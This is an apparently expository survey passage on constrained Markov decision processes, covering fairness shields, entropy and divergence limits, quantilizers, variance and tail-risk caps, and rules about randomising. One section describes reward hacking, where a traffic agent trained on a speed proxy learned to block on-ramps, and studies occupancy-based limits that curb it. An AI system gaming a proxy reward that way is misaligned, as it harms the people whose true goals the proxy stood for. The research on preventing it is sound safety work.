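Tu and colleagues' results show how easily expected benefits can be equalised when all the processes that share a resource are identical. Averaging any policy over every relabelling of the processes gives each one the same expected benefit and leaves the total unchanged. The fairest policy in expectation therefore also maximises the total, but it may decide by lottery which processes benefit.

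Hall and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that a controller must assign twice to two agents. Each time, it can give the whole task to one agent, at a cost of 10 to that agent, or split it, at a cost of 8 to each. The aim is to keep the larger of the two agents' costs low, which can mean four things:

| Policy | Larger expected cost, summed over stages | Expected larger cost, summed over stages | Larger expected total | Expected larger total |
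|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split both times | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| One agent, then the other | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| New coin flip each time | 10 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| One coin flip for who goes first | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

An upper limit on any of the first three measures can be written as a set of linear constraints on the ordinary per-time-step occupancy measure. The limit on the expected larger cost at each stage remains linear if any other welfare function replaces the larger cost, because the function's value for each state and action is a fixed weight.

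The per-time-step measure does not determine the expected larger total. The two coin-flipping policies have the same measure, but the one that makes new flips scores 15 and the other scores 10, because new flips give one agent both tasks half the time. As with spending, storing each agent's accumulated cost in the state fixes this.

This works for any welfare function, including Nash welfare. A floor on the Nash welfare of *expected* benefits is only convex, but a floor on the *expected* Nash welfare of what people actually receive is linear once the state includes the running totals. (Adding 1 to each total avoids the logarithm of zero.)

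Rates change in the same way. If the state counts applicants and approvals in each group, each final state determines the approval rates. The requirement that the rates differ by at most 10 percentage points in at least 95% of runs is then a linear chance constraint, even if the policy affects who applies. For two groups and 100 applicants, the final counts can take 176,851 values, compared with about $10^{60}$ possible histories of group membership and decisions.

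*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) uses such counters to enforce fairness in every run. A shield watches a classifier's decisions and overrules some of them, at the lowest expected cost that guarantees an acceptable gap at the end. The paper tests classifiers on four datasets, and most of the training methods were designed to promote fairness. Without a shield, the gap in approval rates was too large after 100 decisions in 44% of cases, and the gap in approval rates among qualified people was too large after 75 decisions in 65% of cases. With a shield, every run met the limit.

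Meeting the limit in each period doesn't guarantee meeting it overall, as the bank with blue and red applicants shows. Cano and colleagues solve this with the same method as the scan over common rates. They keep each group's rate within one fixed band in every period, which keeps its overall rate within that band too. But this may be impossible with few applicants. For example, a group of two can only have a rate of 0, 0.5 or 1, so no decisions can put its rate between 0.2 and 0.4.

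A fair procedure can also look unfair when it has made only a few decisions. If a platform chooses between two companies' adverts by a fair coin flip, each company's share lies between 40% and 60% only 66% of the time after ten adverts, but 96% of the time after 100. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) describes a shield meant to keep the share inside such a band after an initial period and make it converge to a target. The shield overrules decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the share moves away from the target. A constraint on long-run frequencies can express the target but not the band, which depends on the count at every step.

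### Fairness along the way

Equal totals at the end of a run can hide a long period of inequality. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The second sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country receives 40,000 under both plans, but under the first, A is ahead by 20,000 after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three.

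Their framework has three parts: a status for each person, such as the number of vaccines received so far; a function that combines the statuses into a fairness score; and a rule for when to assess fairness. The timing rule distinguishes four notions:

| Notion | When to assess fairness | Memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | At the end | Everyone's status |
| Anytime | After every step | Everyone's status |
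| Periodic | Every $p$ steps | Status and a counter from 0 to $p-1$ |
| Bounded | When some event occurs, such as every millionth vaccine | Status and whatever detects the event |

With this memory, the score at each assessment depends only on the current state, so a floor on the expected sum of the scores is linear. A floor on the expected score at the worst assessment also requires the state to store the lowest score so far.

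Alamdari and colleagues prove that finite memory can track the statuses only under a condition like the one for reward machines, so it can track a status that counts vaccines only if there is a deadline.

Finite memory can still be very large. In one experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps and gives it to one of five customers. Each customer is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. By the end, the five customers' doughnut counts can take about 97 million combinations of values, so Alamdari and colleagues trained neural networks instead of solving a linear program. The reward at each step was the Nash welfare of the counts so far, or zero if the doughnut was wasted.

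They compared several kinds of memory, including the full counts, the counts minus the smallest one, and a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. Their method, FairQCM, stored the full counts and created extra training examples by working out, after each real step, what would have happened with other counts. This was possible because the counts don't affect who comes to the counter. FairQCM achieved the highest welfare of the learned policies. The learner that stored the full counts without the extra examples did worse, so the advantage came from the examples and not from a better memory. The recurrent network beat some of the explicit memories and learned to avoid waste sooner.

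In a second experiment, a bank made 40 lending decisions among four people, two in each group. One group started with a repayment probability of 0.5 and the other with 0.9. A borrower's probability rose by 0.1 after each repayment and fell by 0.1 after each default. At every step, the bank lost points for the difference between the groups' total numbers of loans, and it had to make a profit of at least 10%. FairQCM again had the best fairness score, and every method reached the profit target. The score compared numbers of loans rather than approval rates, so the memory didn't have to record how often each group had applied.

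## What do convex but non-linear constraints add?

A floor on Nash welfare passes the mixture test but has a curved boundary, so no finite list of linear constraints reproduces it. Several safety requirements are also convex with curved boundaries, because they concern how an agent spreads its visits rather than how much of one cost it accumulates. They are easier to state if we scale the occupancy measure so that its entries add up to 1 and can be read as shares of the agent's time.

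An inspection robot that should keep covering its whole site might have a floor on the entropy of its visits,

$$H(x)=-\sum_i x_i\log x_i\ge h,$$

where $i$ runs over the entries. Entropy is 0 if the robot spends all its time on one entry and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if it divides its time evenly among $n$ entries. A second requirement is that the shares stay within some distance of a target, such as an expert's shares. A third caps the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a trusted reference policy, $\sum_i x_i\log(x_i/x^{\text{ref}}_i)\le\delta$, which is zero when the two measures agree.

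A lower limit on entropy is a convex constraint, but an upper limit generally is not. A mixture of two measures has at least the weighted average of their entropies, so it meets any lower limit that both measures meet, but it can exceed an upper limit that both meet. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) gives the lower limit as an example of a convex constraint, but its formula omits the minus sign, which turns it into an upper limit.

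Whether a distance limit is linear depends on how distance is measured. If it is the sum of the absolute differences, the designer can add one variable per entry, require it to be at least as large as the difference in either direction, and cap the sum of these variables. For 100 entries this takes 201 linear constraints. A limit on Euclidean distance has a curved boundary. Grontas and colleagues note that the result is a second-order cone program, which standard solvers also handle, though not for very large models.

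### Replacing a curve with tangents

A planner that has only a linear program can still handle a convex requirement $g(x)\le0$. It first solves the program without the requirement. If the solution breaks it, the planner picks a point $y$ on the boundary near that solution, adds the tangent plane there, and solves again:

$$g(y)+\nabla g(y)\cdot(x-y)\le0.$$

A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the new constraint excludes no acceptable measure.

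For the entropy floor, most of the terms cancel because the shares add up to 1, and what remains is

$$\sum_i x_i\,(-\log y_i)\ge h.$$

This is an ordinary lower bound on an expected reward. The agent receives $-\log y_i$ for each step spent on entry $i$, so it receives more for entries with smaller shares in $y$.

Suppose a robot can move freely among three zones with rewards of 2, 1 and 0 per step, and the entropy of its time shares across the zones must be at least 0.9 (the maximum is 1.10). The logarithm is infinite at a share of zero, so the planner takes each tangent at the point where the line from its last solution to the even split reaches an entropy of 0.9. The first such point is (64%, 18%, 18%). The tangent there is a linear constraint that scores each step in the first zone 0.44 and each step in the other two 1.72, and requires an average score of at least 0.9.

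| Tangents so far | Shares of the three zones | Reward per step | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.000 | 0 |
| 1 | 64%, 36%, 0% | 1.642 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 64%, 25%, 11% | 1.531 | 0.874 |
| 3 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.506 | 0.893 |
| Exact optimum | 62%, 27%, 12% | 1.501 | 0.900 |

All the intermediate solutions fall below the entropy floor, so a planner that stops early must correct the last one. Moving it 1.6% of the way towards the even split raises its entropy to the required 0.9 and gives a reward of 1.498. The linear program's value is at least the true optimum, so the corrected plan's reward is within 0.008 of that optimum.

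Approximating the whole boundary in advance would take far more computation. For a ball, dividing the error by four takes about twice as many tangents in two dimensions but about 1,000 times as many in eleven. Adding tangents only where the last solution landed avoids most of that computation, though the number of tangents can still grow with the number of entries.

### Solving a sequence of reward problems

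Approximating a convex constraint with tangents requires a linear program, which requires a list of all the states. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) shows that any algorithm that can maximise an ordinary reward can also minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure, if the reward changes from round to round.

No single fixed reward is enough in general, because every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, while the policy with the highest entropy may have to randomise. In a related result, Subramani and colleagues prove that objectives with a regularisation term can express some tasks that ordinary rewards, reward machines and temporal logic cannot.

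In one version of the method, each round starts from the average of the measures found so far. The gradient of the convex function at that average gives the rate at which the function rises as each entry of the measure increases. The agent uses these rates as penalties, finds the policy with the lowest total penalty, and adds that policy's measure to the average. If the aim is to spread time evenly over two zones, the zone with fewer visits so far has the lower penalty, so the agent goes there and stays. The next round sends it to the other zone. The average of the measures approaches an even split, even though each policy favors one zone.

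After $K$ rounds the error is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, so making it ten times smaller can take 100 times as many rounds. Zahavy and colleagues extend the method to convex constraints by adding each constraint's gradient, weighted by a multiplier, to the costs, so the agent still receives a single cost per step.

The result is an average of measures, which an agent obtains by drawing one of the $K$ policies at random at the start of each run. This is awkward when each policy is a large neural network, because averaging the networks' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. Algorithms from the past two years are therefore designed to give a guarantee on the last policy.

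Grontas and colleagues assume known transition probabilities. Their algorithm alternates between solving an MDP with a small quadratic penalty for moving away from the current estimate and projecting the result onto the constraint set. The last iterate converges to a solution. If no policy can meet the constraints, the algorithm detects this and returns a policy that violates them as little as possible.

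Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, train the policy's parameters directly from sampled runs to maximise entropy minus a penalty on the square of the violation. Their method estimates the occupancy measure from each batch of runs and uses the gradients at that estimate as rewards. In finite MDPs, the last policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best entropy and exceeds the constraint by at most $\varepsilon$ in expectation. The closest earlier method only guaranteed that the violation averaged over all training rounds was small. That guarantee would hold even if the policy exceeded the limit by 1 in half the rounds and stayed 1 below it in the rest.

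### At most $k$ times the reference

Limits relative to a trusted policy need not be curved. A designer can require

$$x(s,a)\le k\,x^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s,a,$$

which is one linear constraint per entry, since the reference values are fixed numbers. Now take any cost function $c$ with no negative values, multiply each inequality by $c(s,a)$ and add them up:

$$\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x(s,a)\le k\sum_{s,a}c(s,a)\,x^{\text{ref}}(s,a).$$

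The agent's expected cost under $c$ is at most $k$ times the reference policy's. The designer does not need to specify $c$, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of. No weaker requirement gives the same protection, because if some entry of the agent's occupancy measure exceeded $k$ times its reference value, a cost of 1 on that entry alone would break the bound.

Suppose the trusted operator follows the earlier policy that runs the machine fast on 10% of normal steps, which has a value of 10.81. With $k=2$, the best policy doubles both the number of fast steps and the number of visits to the degraded state, and has a value of 11.61. If running fast also wears down a bearing that the model omits, the expected wear at most doubles.

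The guarantee covers only costs that are summed over steps, where each step's cost depends on the state as currently defined. In the venting example, the single-coin controller satisfies a cap with $k=1$ relative to the controller that vents at one random step, although only the single-coin controller ever vents twice. To cover a cost such as a penalty for venting twice, the designer has to apply the cap to a state that records the relevant earlier events. If the state is the full history, the cap makes every run at most $k$ times as likely as under the reference, and the bound holds for every non-negative cost of a run.

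For a single decision, the best policy under this cap gives the most valuable action $k$ times its reference probability, then does the same for the next most valuable, and stops when the probabilities add up to 1. In effect, it samples from the top $1/k$ of the reference distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule and called it a quantilizer. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an agent that samples from the top 10% has at most 10 times the reference's expected cost, and no strategy with that guarantee does better.

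Taylor also showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent samples from the top 10% separately at each of five steps, a run that needs five particular actions can become 100,000 times as likely. Capping the occupancy measure of whole runs avoids this compounding. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea from single actions to policies and replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. It also shows that a stationary policy is enough under ordinary discounting. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) proves that such a policy can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

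The cap forbids anything the reference never does, even if it would be an improvement. It also allows the reference's faults to occur up to $k$ times as often, so if the reference causes an accident in 1% of runs, $k=10$ allows accidents in 10%. *When to use quantilization* concludes that the method beats plain imitation only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one.

### Divergence limits and reward hacking

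*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a non-linear constraint for a related problem. Designers often train an agent on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want. In the paper's traffic simulator, the true aim is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. Under human-like driving, higher average speed accompanies shorter commutes, but an agent trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move freely. This behaviour is called reward hacking.

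Let $r$ be the correlation between the two rewards over the reference policy's visits. Measure the agent's gains over the reference in standard deviations of each reward, $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$. Then, for any agent that avoids entries the reference never visits,

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac1r\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(x(s,a)-x^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{x^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

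The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the true reward and a remainder. Under the reference $x^{\text{ref}}$, the remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $x^{\text{ref}}$ to $x$ shifts the remainder's mean by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from the true reward.

With $r=0.8$ and $\chi^2=0.25$, the remainder can account for at most 0.3 of the proxy's gain. If the proxy rises by 0.45, the true reward rises by at least 0.19. If the proxy rises by less than 0.3, the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the bound positive.

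The three kinds of limit differ greatly in how tightly they restrict rare events. Any policy that keeps every entry within $k$ times its reference value has $\chi^2\le k-1$ and a KL divergence of at most $\log k$, but the converse fails. Suppose the reference spends one millionth of its time in a dangerous state.

| Limit | Largest share of time in the dangerous state |
|---|---|
| Every entry at most twice its reference value | 1 in 500,000 |
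| $\chi^2\le1$ | About 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence at most $\log 2$ | About 1 in 15 |

A designer who fears rare catastrophes should therefore prefer the linear cap. The $\chi^2$ limit suits a designer who has a proxy with a known correlation and wants more room to improve on the reference.

Training language models from human feedback usually penalises the KL divergence between action distributions instead, but small changes in action can add up. In the paper's simulator of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference stayed close to it in actions but drove patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on action distributions can almost never guarantee an improvement in true reward.

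Their experiments penalise divergence instead of capping it, and train a second network to estimate the ratio between the two measures. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Simulation | Reference | Proxy alone | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
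| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The glucose result is the clearest. Limiting actions gained nothing, while limiting occupancy closed most of the gap to training on the true reward. The choice of $\chi^2$ over KL matters less. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on the states visited did best, at −10.24. For a language model that gives a single response, limits on actions and on occupancy are the same. There, $\chi^2$ scored 16.94 and KL scored 16.81, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

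### Even on average, uneven in every run

Suppose an agent must divide its time evenly between two zones, but it flips a coin at the start and stays in one zone forever. Its occupancy measure is split evenly between the zones and has the highest possible entropy, even though the agent spends each run entirely in one zone.

Let $d$ be the shares of time in a single run, so that $x=\mathbb{E}[d]$. For any convex function $F$, such as the distance from an even split, Jensen's inequality gives

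$$F(\mathbb{E}[d])\le\mathbb{E}[F(d)].$$

A constraint on the occupancy measure limits the left side, while the right side is the average over runs. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences, then for the coin-flipping agent the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Any error makes the runs look closer to the target than they are.

For a weighted sum the two sides are equal, because $w\cdot\mathbb{E}[d]=\mathbb{E}[w\cdot d]$, so a single linear constraint limits exactly the average of that sum over runs. This doesn't extend to a score built from several constraints. For example, "at least 49% of the time in each zone" is two linear constraints, and the coin-flipping agent satisfies both on average but breaks one of them in every run.

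How much the gap matters depends on how many runs count together. If 100 robots each flip a coin, the fleet's share of time in the first zone has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which may be even enough. A robot that an owner deploys once has no fleet to average over. Mutti and colleagues bound the loss from optimising the average measure when the score depends on $n$ runs of $T$ steps in $S$ states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most

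$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the score can change. The bound is useful for its rate and not for its size. With $L=1$, ten states, 100 steps and $\delta=0.05$, it falls to 0.1 only after about 2.9 billion runs.

In one experiment, an agent had 12 steps to match how an expert divided its time, with a third spent in one state and two thirds in another. As in the three-state experiment, only the policy that used its history succeeded in every run.

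The later algorithms of Grontas, Wolf and their colleagues also work with the average measure, so their guarantees don't cover how evenly a single run divides its time among the zones. The designer can control this by tracking the time spent in each zone. A lower bound on the expected entropy of a run's time shares then becomes a linear constraint, just as running totals made this possible for Nash welfare. With three zones and 100 steps, there are 5,151 possible combinations of final counts.

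## Which requirements stay out of reach however much the agent remembers?

If the state records enough of a run, a limit on the average of any score of the whole run is linear in the occupancy measure. Such limits can express budgets, deadlines, temporal order and evenness within a run, but not a cap on variance, a choice between two limits, a ban on randomising, or a rule about the agent's chances at every moment. In most of these cases, mixing two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one even if the state holds the full history. A designer can often still use linear programs, but has to solve several of them or accept a different requirement.

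### Variance

Suppose an owner wants predictable costs and caps the variance of the total cost at 16. A policy that always costs 0 has a variance of 0, and so does one that always costs 10. If a coin flip decides between them, the average cost is 5 and every run is 5 away from it. The variance is then 25, so the cap fails the mixture test.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, locate the difficulty in the formula. Let $C$ be the total cost. Once the state includes the running total, $\mathbb{E}[C]$ and $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ are both linear in the occupancy measure, but a variance cap of $v$ requires

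$$\mathbb{E}[C^2]\le v+(\mathbb{E}[C])^2.$$

If we plot $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ against $\mathbb{E}[C]$, the acceptable points lie on or below a parabola, and a line segment between two of them can pass above the parabola. The two sure costs correspond to the points (0, 0) and (10, 100). Their midpoint is (5, 50), but at an average cost of 5 the cap allows at most $16+25=41$.

The usual workaround is to choose a target $m$ and limit the average squared distance from it, $\mathbb{E}[(C-m)^2]\le v$. This is linear, because each possible total has a fixed squared distance. It is also safe, because

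$$\mathbb{E}[(C-m)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(C)+(\mathbb{E}[C]-m)^2.$$

The drawback is that this constraint excludes policies whose costs are predictable but far from the target. With $m=5$ and $v=16$, it rejects a sure cost of 0 and a sure cost of 10, since each is at a squared distance of 25 from $m$.

A designer with no natural target can try a range of targets, because a policy meets the variance cap exactly when it meets the target version with $m$ set to its own average. If costs range from 0 to 10 and targets are spaced 0.2 apart, the designer solves 51 linear programs, one for each target. Every policy's average is within 0.1 of some target, so raising the limit from 16 to 16.01 keeps every policy that meets the original cap feasible in at least one program. The best of the 51 solutions is therefore at least as good as the best policy under the original cap, and its variance is at most 16.01.

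Mannor and Tsitsiklis scan over the average in a similar way. As with a budget counter, the running time is polynomial in the size of the costs but not in their number of digits. They also prove that deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their proof, half of the runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the rest, the agent goes through a list of numbers and adds or subtracts each one. The variance can be zero only if the list can be split into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether it can is a classic NP-hard problem. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still found no efficient approach to accumulated rewards in earlier work.

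A variance cap can also make an agent give up reward. In another example from Mannor and Tsitsiklis, an agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then take a further reward of 1. To keep the variance at zero, it must refuse the second reward if it received 1 at first. An owner who minds only unexpectedly low totals would do better with a score that rises more slowly as the total reward grows. For example, the average square root of the total is higher for a sure 5 (2.24) than for an even chance of 11 or nothing (1.66). The average of such a score is linear in the occupancy measure once the state includes the running total.

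The running total is needed here. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider rewards that depend only on the current state and action, with a discount factor of at least 0.5. They prove that if two such rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, one reward's total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other's. Therefore, no such reward can reproduce the square root of another reward's total on every trajectory.

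### The average over the worst runs

An owner who fears expensive runs may limit the average cost of the worst 5% or the worst half of them. This tail average is also known as conditional value at risk. Take the worst half. A sure cost of 1 has a tail average of 1. So does a gamble that costs 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, because half of its worst half costs 2 and the other half costs 0. Their even mixture costs 2 with probability 1/8 and 1 with probability 1/2. Its worst half contains all the runs that cost 2 and enough of those that cost 1 to make up the rest, so it averages

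$$\frac{\tfrac18\cdot2+\tfrac38\cdot1}{\tfrac12}=1.25.$$

A cap of 1 allows both policies but not their mixture.

This is consistent with the common description of the tail average as a convex risk measure, because "convex" there refers to splitting a cost, not to choosing between costs at random. Splitting never raises the tail average above the average of the two original tail averages. For example, if the owner pays half of the sure cost and half of the gamble's cost in every run, the total is 1.5 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise, and the worst half averages 1. *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function* (2012) distinguishes these two kinds of convexity. A mixture of policies is a random choice, so the convexity that matters for diversifying investments doesn't help here.

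The formula that Carpin, Chow and Pavone (2016), in *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria*, use suggests a workaround. For the worst half, it is

$$\text{tail average}=\min_{\theta}\Big(\theta+2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\theta,0)\big]\Big),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. For the worst 5%, the factor 2 becomes 20. With $\theta$ fixed, the expression in brackets is a constant plus an expected excess over a threshold, which is linear once the state includes the running cost.

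| Policy | Expression with threshold 0 | Expression with threshold 1 | Tail average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure cost of 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of 2 with probability 1/4 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Even mixture | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Any policy that satisfies the constraint at a single threshold keeps its tail average within the cap, since the tail average can't exceed the expression. But with a cap of 1, a threshold of 0 rules out the sure cost and a threshold of 1 rules out the gamble. To consider every acceptable policy, the designer solves one program per threshold and keeps the best result. The expression's minimum always occurs at one of the possible totals, so if the totals are whole dollars from 0 to 100, 101 programs give the exact answer.

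Carpin and colleagues instead make the threshold a variable, which gives a bilinear program, one with products of unknowns. They minimise the tail average of the time a robot takes to reach a location, where moving faster makes failure more likely. They don't fix the length of a run in advance, so they assume that every policy eventually ends the run and add a time-out. The result can approximate the original problem to any precision.

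An agent that only has to minimise a tail average, rather than keep it under a cap, never needs to randomise. For any fixed threshold, the expression for a mixture of two policies is the weighted average of their expressions, so the mixture's tail average is at least the weighted average of theirs. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) mentions this use of the inequality and extends it to spectral risk measures, which combine tail averages at several levels.

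A cap on a percentile is easier to write as a linear constraint than a cap on a tail average. "The 95th percentile of cost is at most 10" means that at least 95% of runs cost at most 10, which is a linear chance constraint once the state tracks the cost. *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that a percentile is neither convex nor concave under mixing. That doesn't matter for a cap, because a mixture of policies that meet the cap also meets it. But like any limit on the chance of overspending, a percentile cap doesn't account for how much a run overspends.

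*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the running total by averaging over the worst steps instead of the worst runs. For a fixed threshold, each constraint is then an ordinary bound on an expected sum over the original states, so standard learning algorithms can handle it. But the constraint no longer measures how bad the worst runs are. Suppose each vent in the two-step venting example counts as 1. One controller flips a coin at the start and vents either twice or never, while another vents at exactly one random step. Both average 1 over the worst half of all steps, but over the worst half of runs the first averages 2 and the second averages 1.

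### Either-or rules

The requirement "reach depot A with probability at least 0.9, or reach depot B with probability at least 0.9" allows a drone that always flies to A and one that always flies to B. A drone that chooses between the depots by a fair coin flip reaches each with probability 0.5, which violates the requirement.

An owner may only have meant that the drone should reach one depot or the other in 90% of runs. That rule is linear because the two depots count as a single target, and the coin-flipping drone satisfies it. The original wording requires the drone to reach the same depot in 90% of runs, which would be necessary if staff waited at only one of them.

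For the original rule, the planner solves one program with the limit on A and another with the limit on B, and keeps the better solution. Etessami and colleagues show that this approach works for any combination of probability bounds joined by "and", "or" and "not". The planner rewrites the combination as a list of options, each containing only bounds that must hold together. The number of options can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. A rule with ten independent choices between two depots requires 1,024 programs, and a rule to meet at least seven of ten limits requires 120, one for each set of seven.

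A binary variable $z$ can replace the list:

$$\Pr(A)\ge0.9\,z,\qquad \Pr(B)\ge0.9\,(1-z),\qquad z\in\{0,1\}.$$

A mixed-integer solver can often rule out many combinations without trying them, although the worst case is still exponential.

Imposing an either-or rule can be harder than checking one. Etessami and colleagues consider promises about a component of a larger system, such as "if the inputs are valid with probability at least 0.9, the outputs are correct with probability at least 0.95". A designer can impose this promise in two ways, by making the inputs valid with probability below 0.9 or by making the outputs correct with probability at least 0.95. To check that no way of choosing the inputs breaks the promise, the designer has to examine only one case, in which the inputs are valid with probability at least 0.9 and the outputs are correct with probability below 0.95.

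### No random choices

Owners may want an agent never to randomise. McMahan gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A ban on randomising fails the mixture test because the stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as a mixture of two deterministic policies usually has to randomise.

Memory can reduce the value lost to such a ban. In the machine example, with a cap of 0.5 degraded visits, the best deterministic stationary policy always runs carefully and has a value of 10, compared with 12.28 for the best randomised policy. But an operator with a clock could run the machine carefully for the first 11 steps and fast from then on. This policy is deterministic, with 0.48 degraded visits and a value of 12.18.

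Finding the best deterministic policy is nevertheless NP-hard, even with memory. In McMahan's 2024 approximation scheme, which rounds rewards instead of costs, the agent stores a demand $v$, the expected reward it must still deliver. When it chooses an action, it also chooses a demand $v_{s'}$ for each possible next state, so that

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\ge v.$$

Suppose the demand is 10 and an action gives a reward of 2 before leading to one of two states with equal probability. The agent can demand 8 in both states, or 16 in one and 0 in the other, and it picks the combination with the lowest cost. Since this choice is a knapsack problem, the planner processes the next states one at a time and rounds the running sum of their demands.

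The resulting policy stays within the cap, and its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best deterministic policy's. For $H$ steps, $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r_{\max}$, the bound on the running time is proportional to

$$\frac{H^7S^5A\,r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

Doubling the number of steps multiplies this by 128. With 50 steps, 100 states, rewards of at most 1 and $\varepsilon=1$, the rounding alone leaves about 505,000 possible demands per state, so the guarantee is mainly theoretical at that size. A second version guarantees a relative error and handles large rewards better, but it requires that rewards not be negative. McMahan shows that efficient approximation is impossible without some assumption of this kind about the rewards.

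### Treating two states alike

Suppose that a lender must accept applicants from two districts with the same probability, and that accepted applicants recommend the lender to people in the second district.

| Policy | District 1, accepted | District 2, accepted | Acceptance probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Always reject | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 and 0 |
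| Even mixture | 0.5 of 1 | 1.5 of 2 | 0.5 and 0.75 |

Both original policies treat the districts alike, but the stationary policy that matches their mixture doesn't. As with equal group rates, this happens because the policy that accepts more people also brings more of them in from one district. Storing more of the past doesn't remove the problem, because the rule requires the agent to ignore part of the state.

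The designer can again fix the common probability and scan over its values, but this works only for a few pairs of states. With 20 pairs, each with its own common probability, a scan in steps of 0.01 would need $101^{20}$ programs, about $10^{40}$.

An agent that doesn't fully observe the state faces many such equations, since it must behave the same way in all states that look alike. As explained earlier, these equations are quadratic when each state always produces the same observation. With a noisy sensor, the degree can be higher. Suppose there are three states, and the sensor reports either "red" or "green", with different probabilities in each state. The agent chooses only two acceptance probabilities, one for each colour, so its acceptance probabilities in the three states must satisfy a linear relation. Written in terms of the occupancy measure, each state's acceptance probability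 is a ratio with a different denominator, so clearing the denominators gives a cubic equation.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) relates this complexity to how much the agent can observe. If only the agent's behaviour after one observation varies, the expected reward is a ratio of polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that can produce that observation. The best memoryless policy may have to randomise. For example, if a charger lies between two cells that look alike, an agent that always goes right never reaches it from the right-hand cell, but an agent that flips a coin to choose its direction at every step eventually reaches it from either cell.

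Finding the best policy without memory is NP-hard. In Müller and Montúfar's 2022 maze experiments, however, optimising over the occupancy measure remained stable as the discount factor approached 1. A competing formulation based on state values failed to converge in about 15% of problems with discount factors of at least 0.9999.

If the agent can remember its own observations and actions, the planner can replace the hidden state with that record. The agent can then use everything in the state, which restores the linear program for a fixed number of steps. But with three observations and two actions, there are about 60 million possible records after ten steps. The planner can instead store the probability of each hidden state given the record, but the problem remains PSPACE-complete. Without a limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case.

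### Rules about every point of a run

The requirement "from wherever it is, the agent must recover with probability at least 0.9" concerns the agent's chances at each moment, not only its overall recovery rate. Suppose a machine may develop a fault that the agent can repair or ignore. One agent draws a random number when the fault occurs and repairs it with probability 0.9. Another makes the same draw at the start of the run and keeps the result private. Both repair 90% of faults, and they have the same occupancy measure even if the state records every past state and action. But after an unlucky draw, the second agent will certainly not repair any fault that occurs. If "wherever it is" includes what the agent has already decided, the requirement fails the same-measure test.

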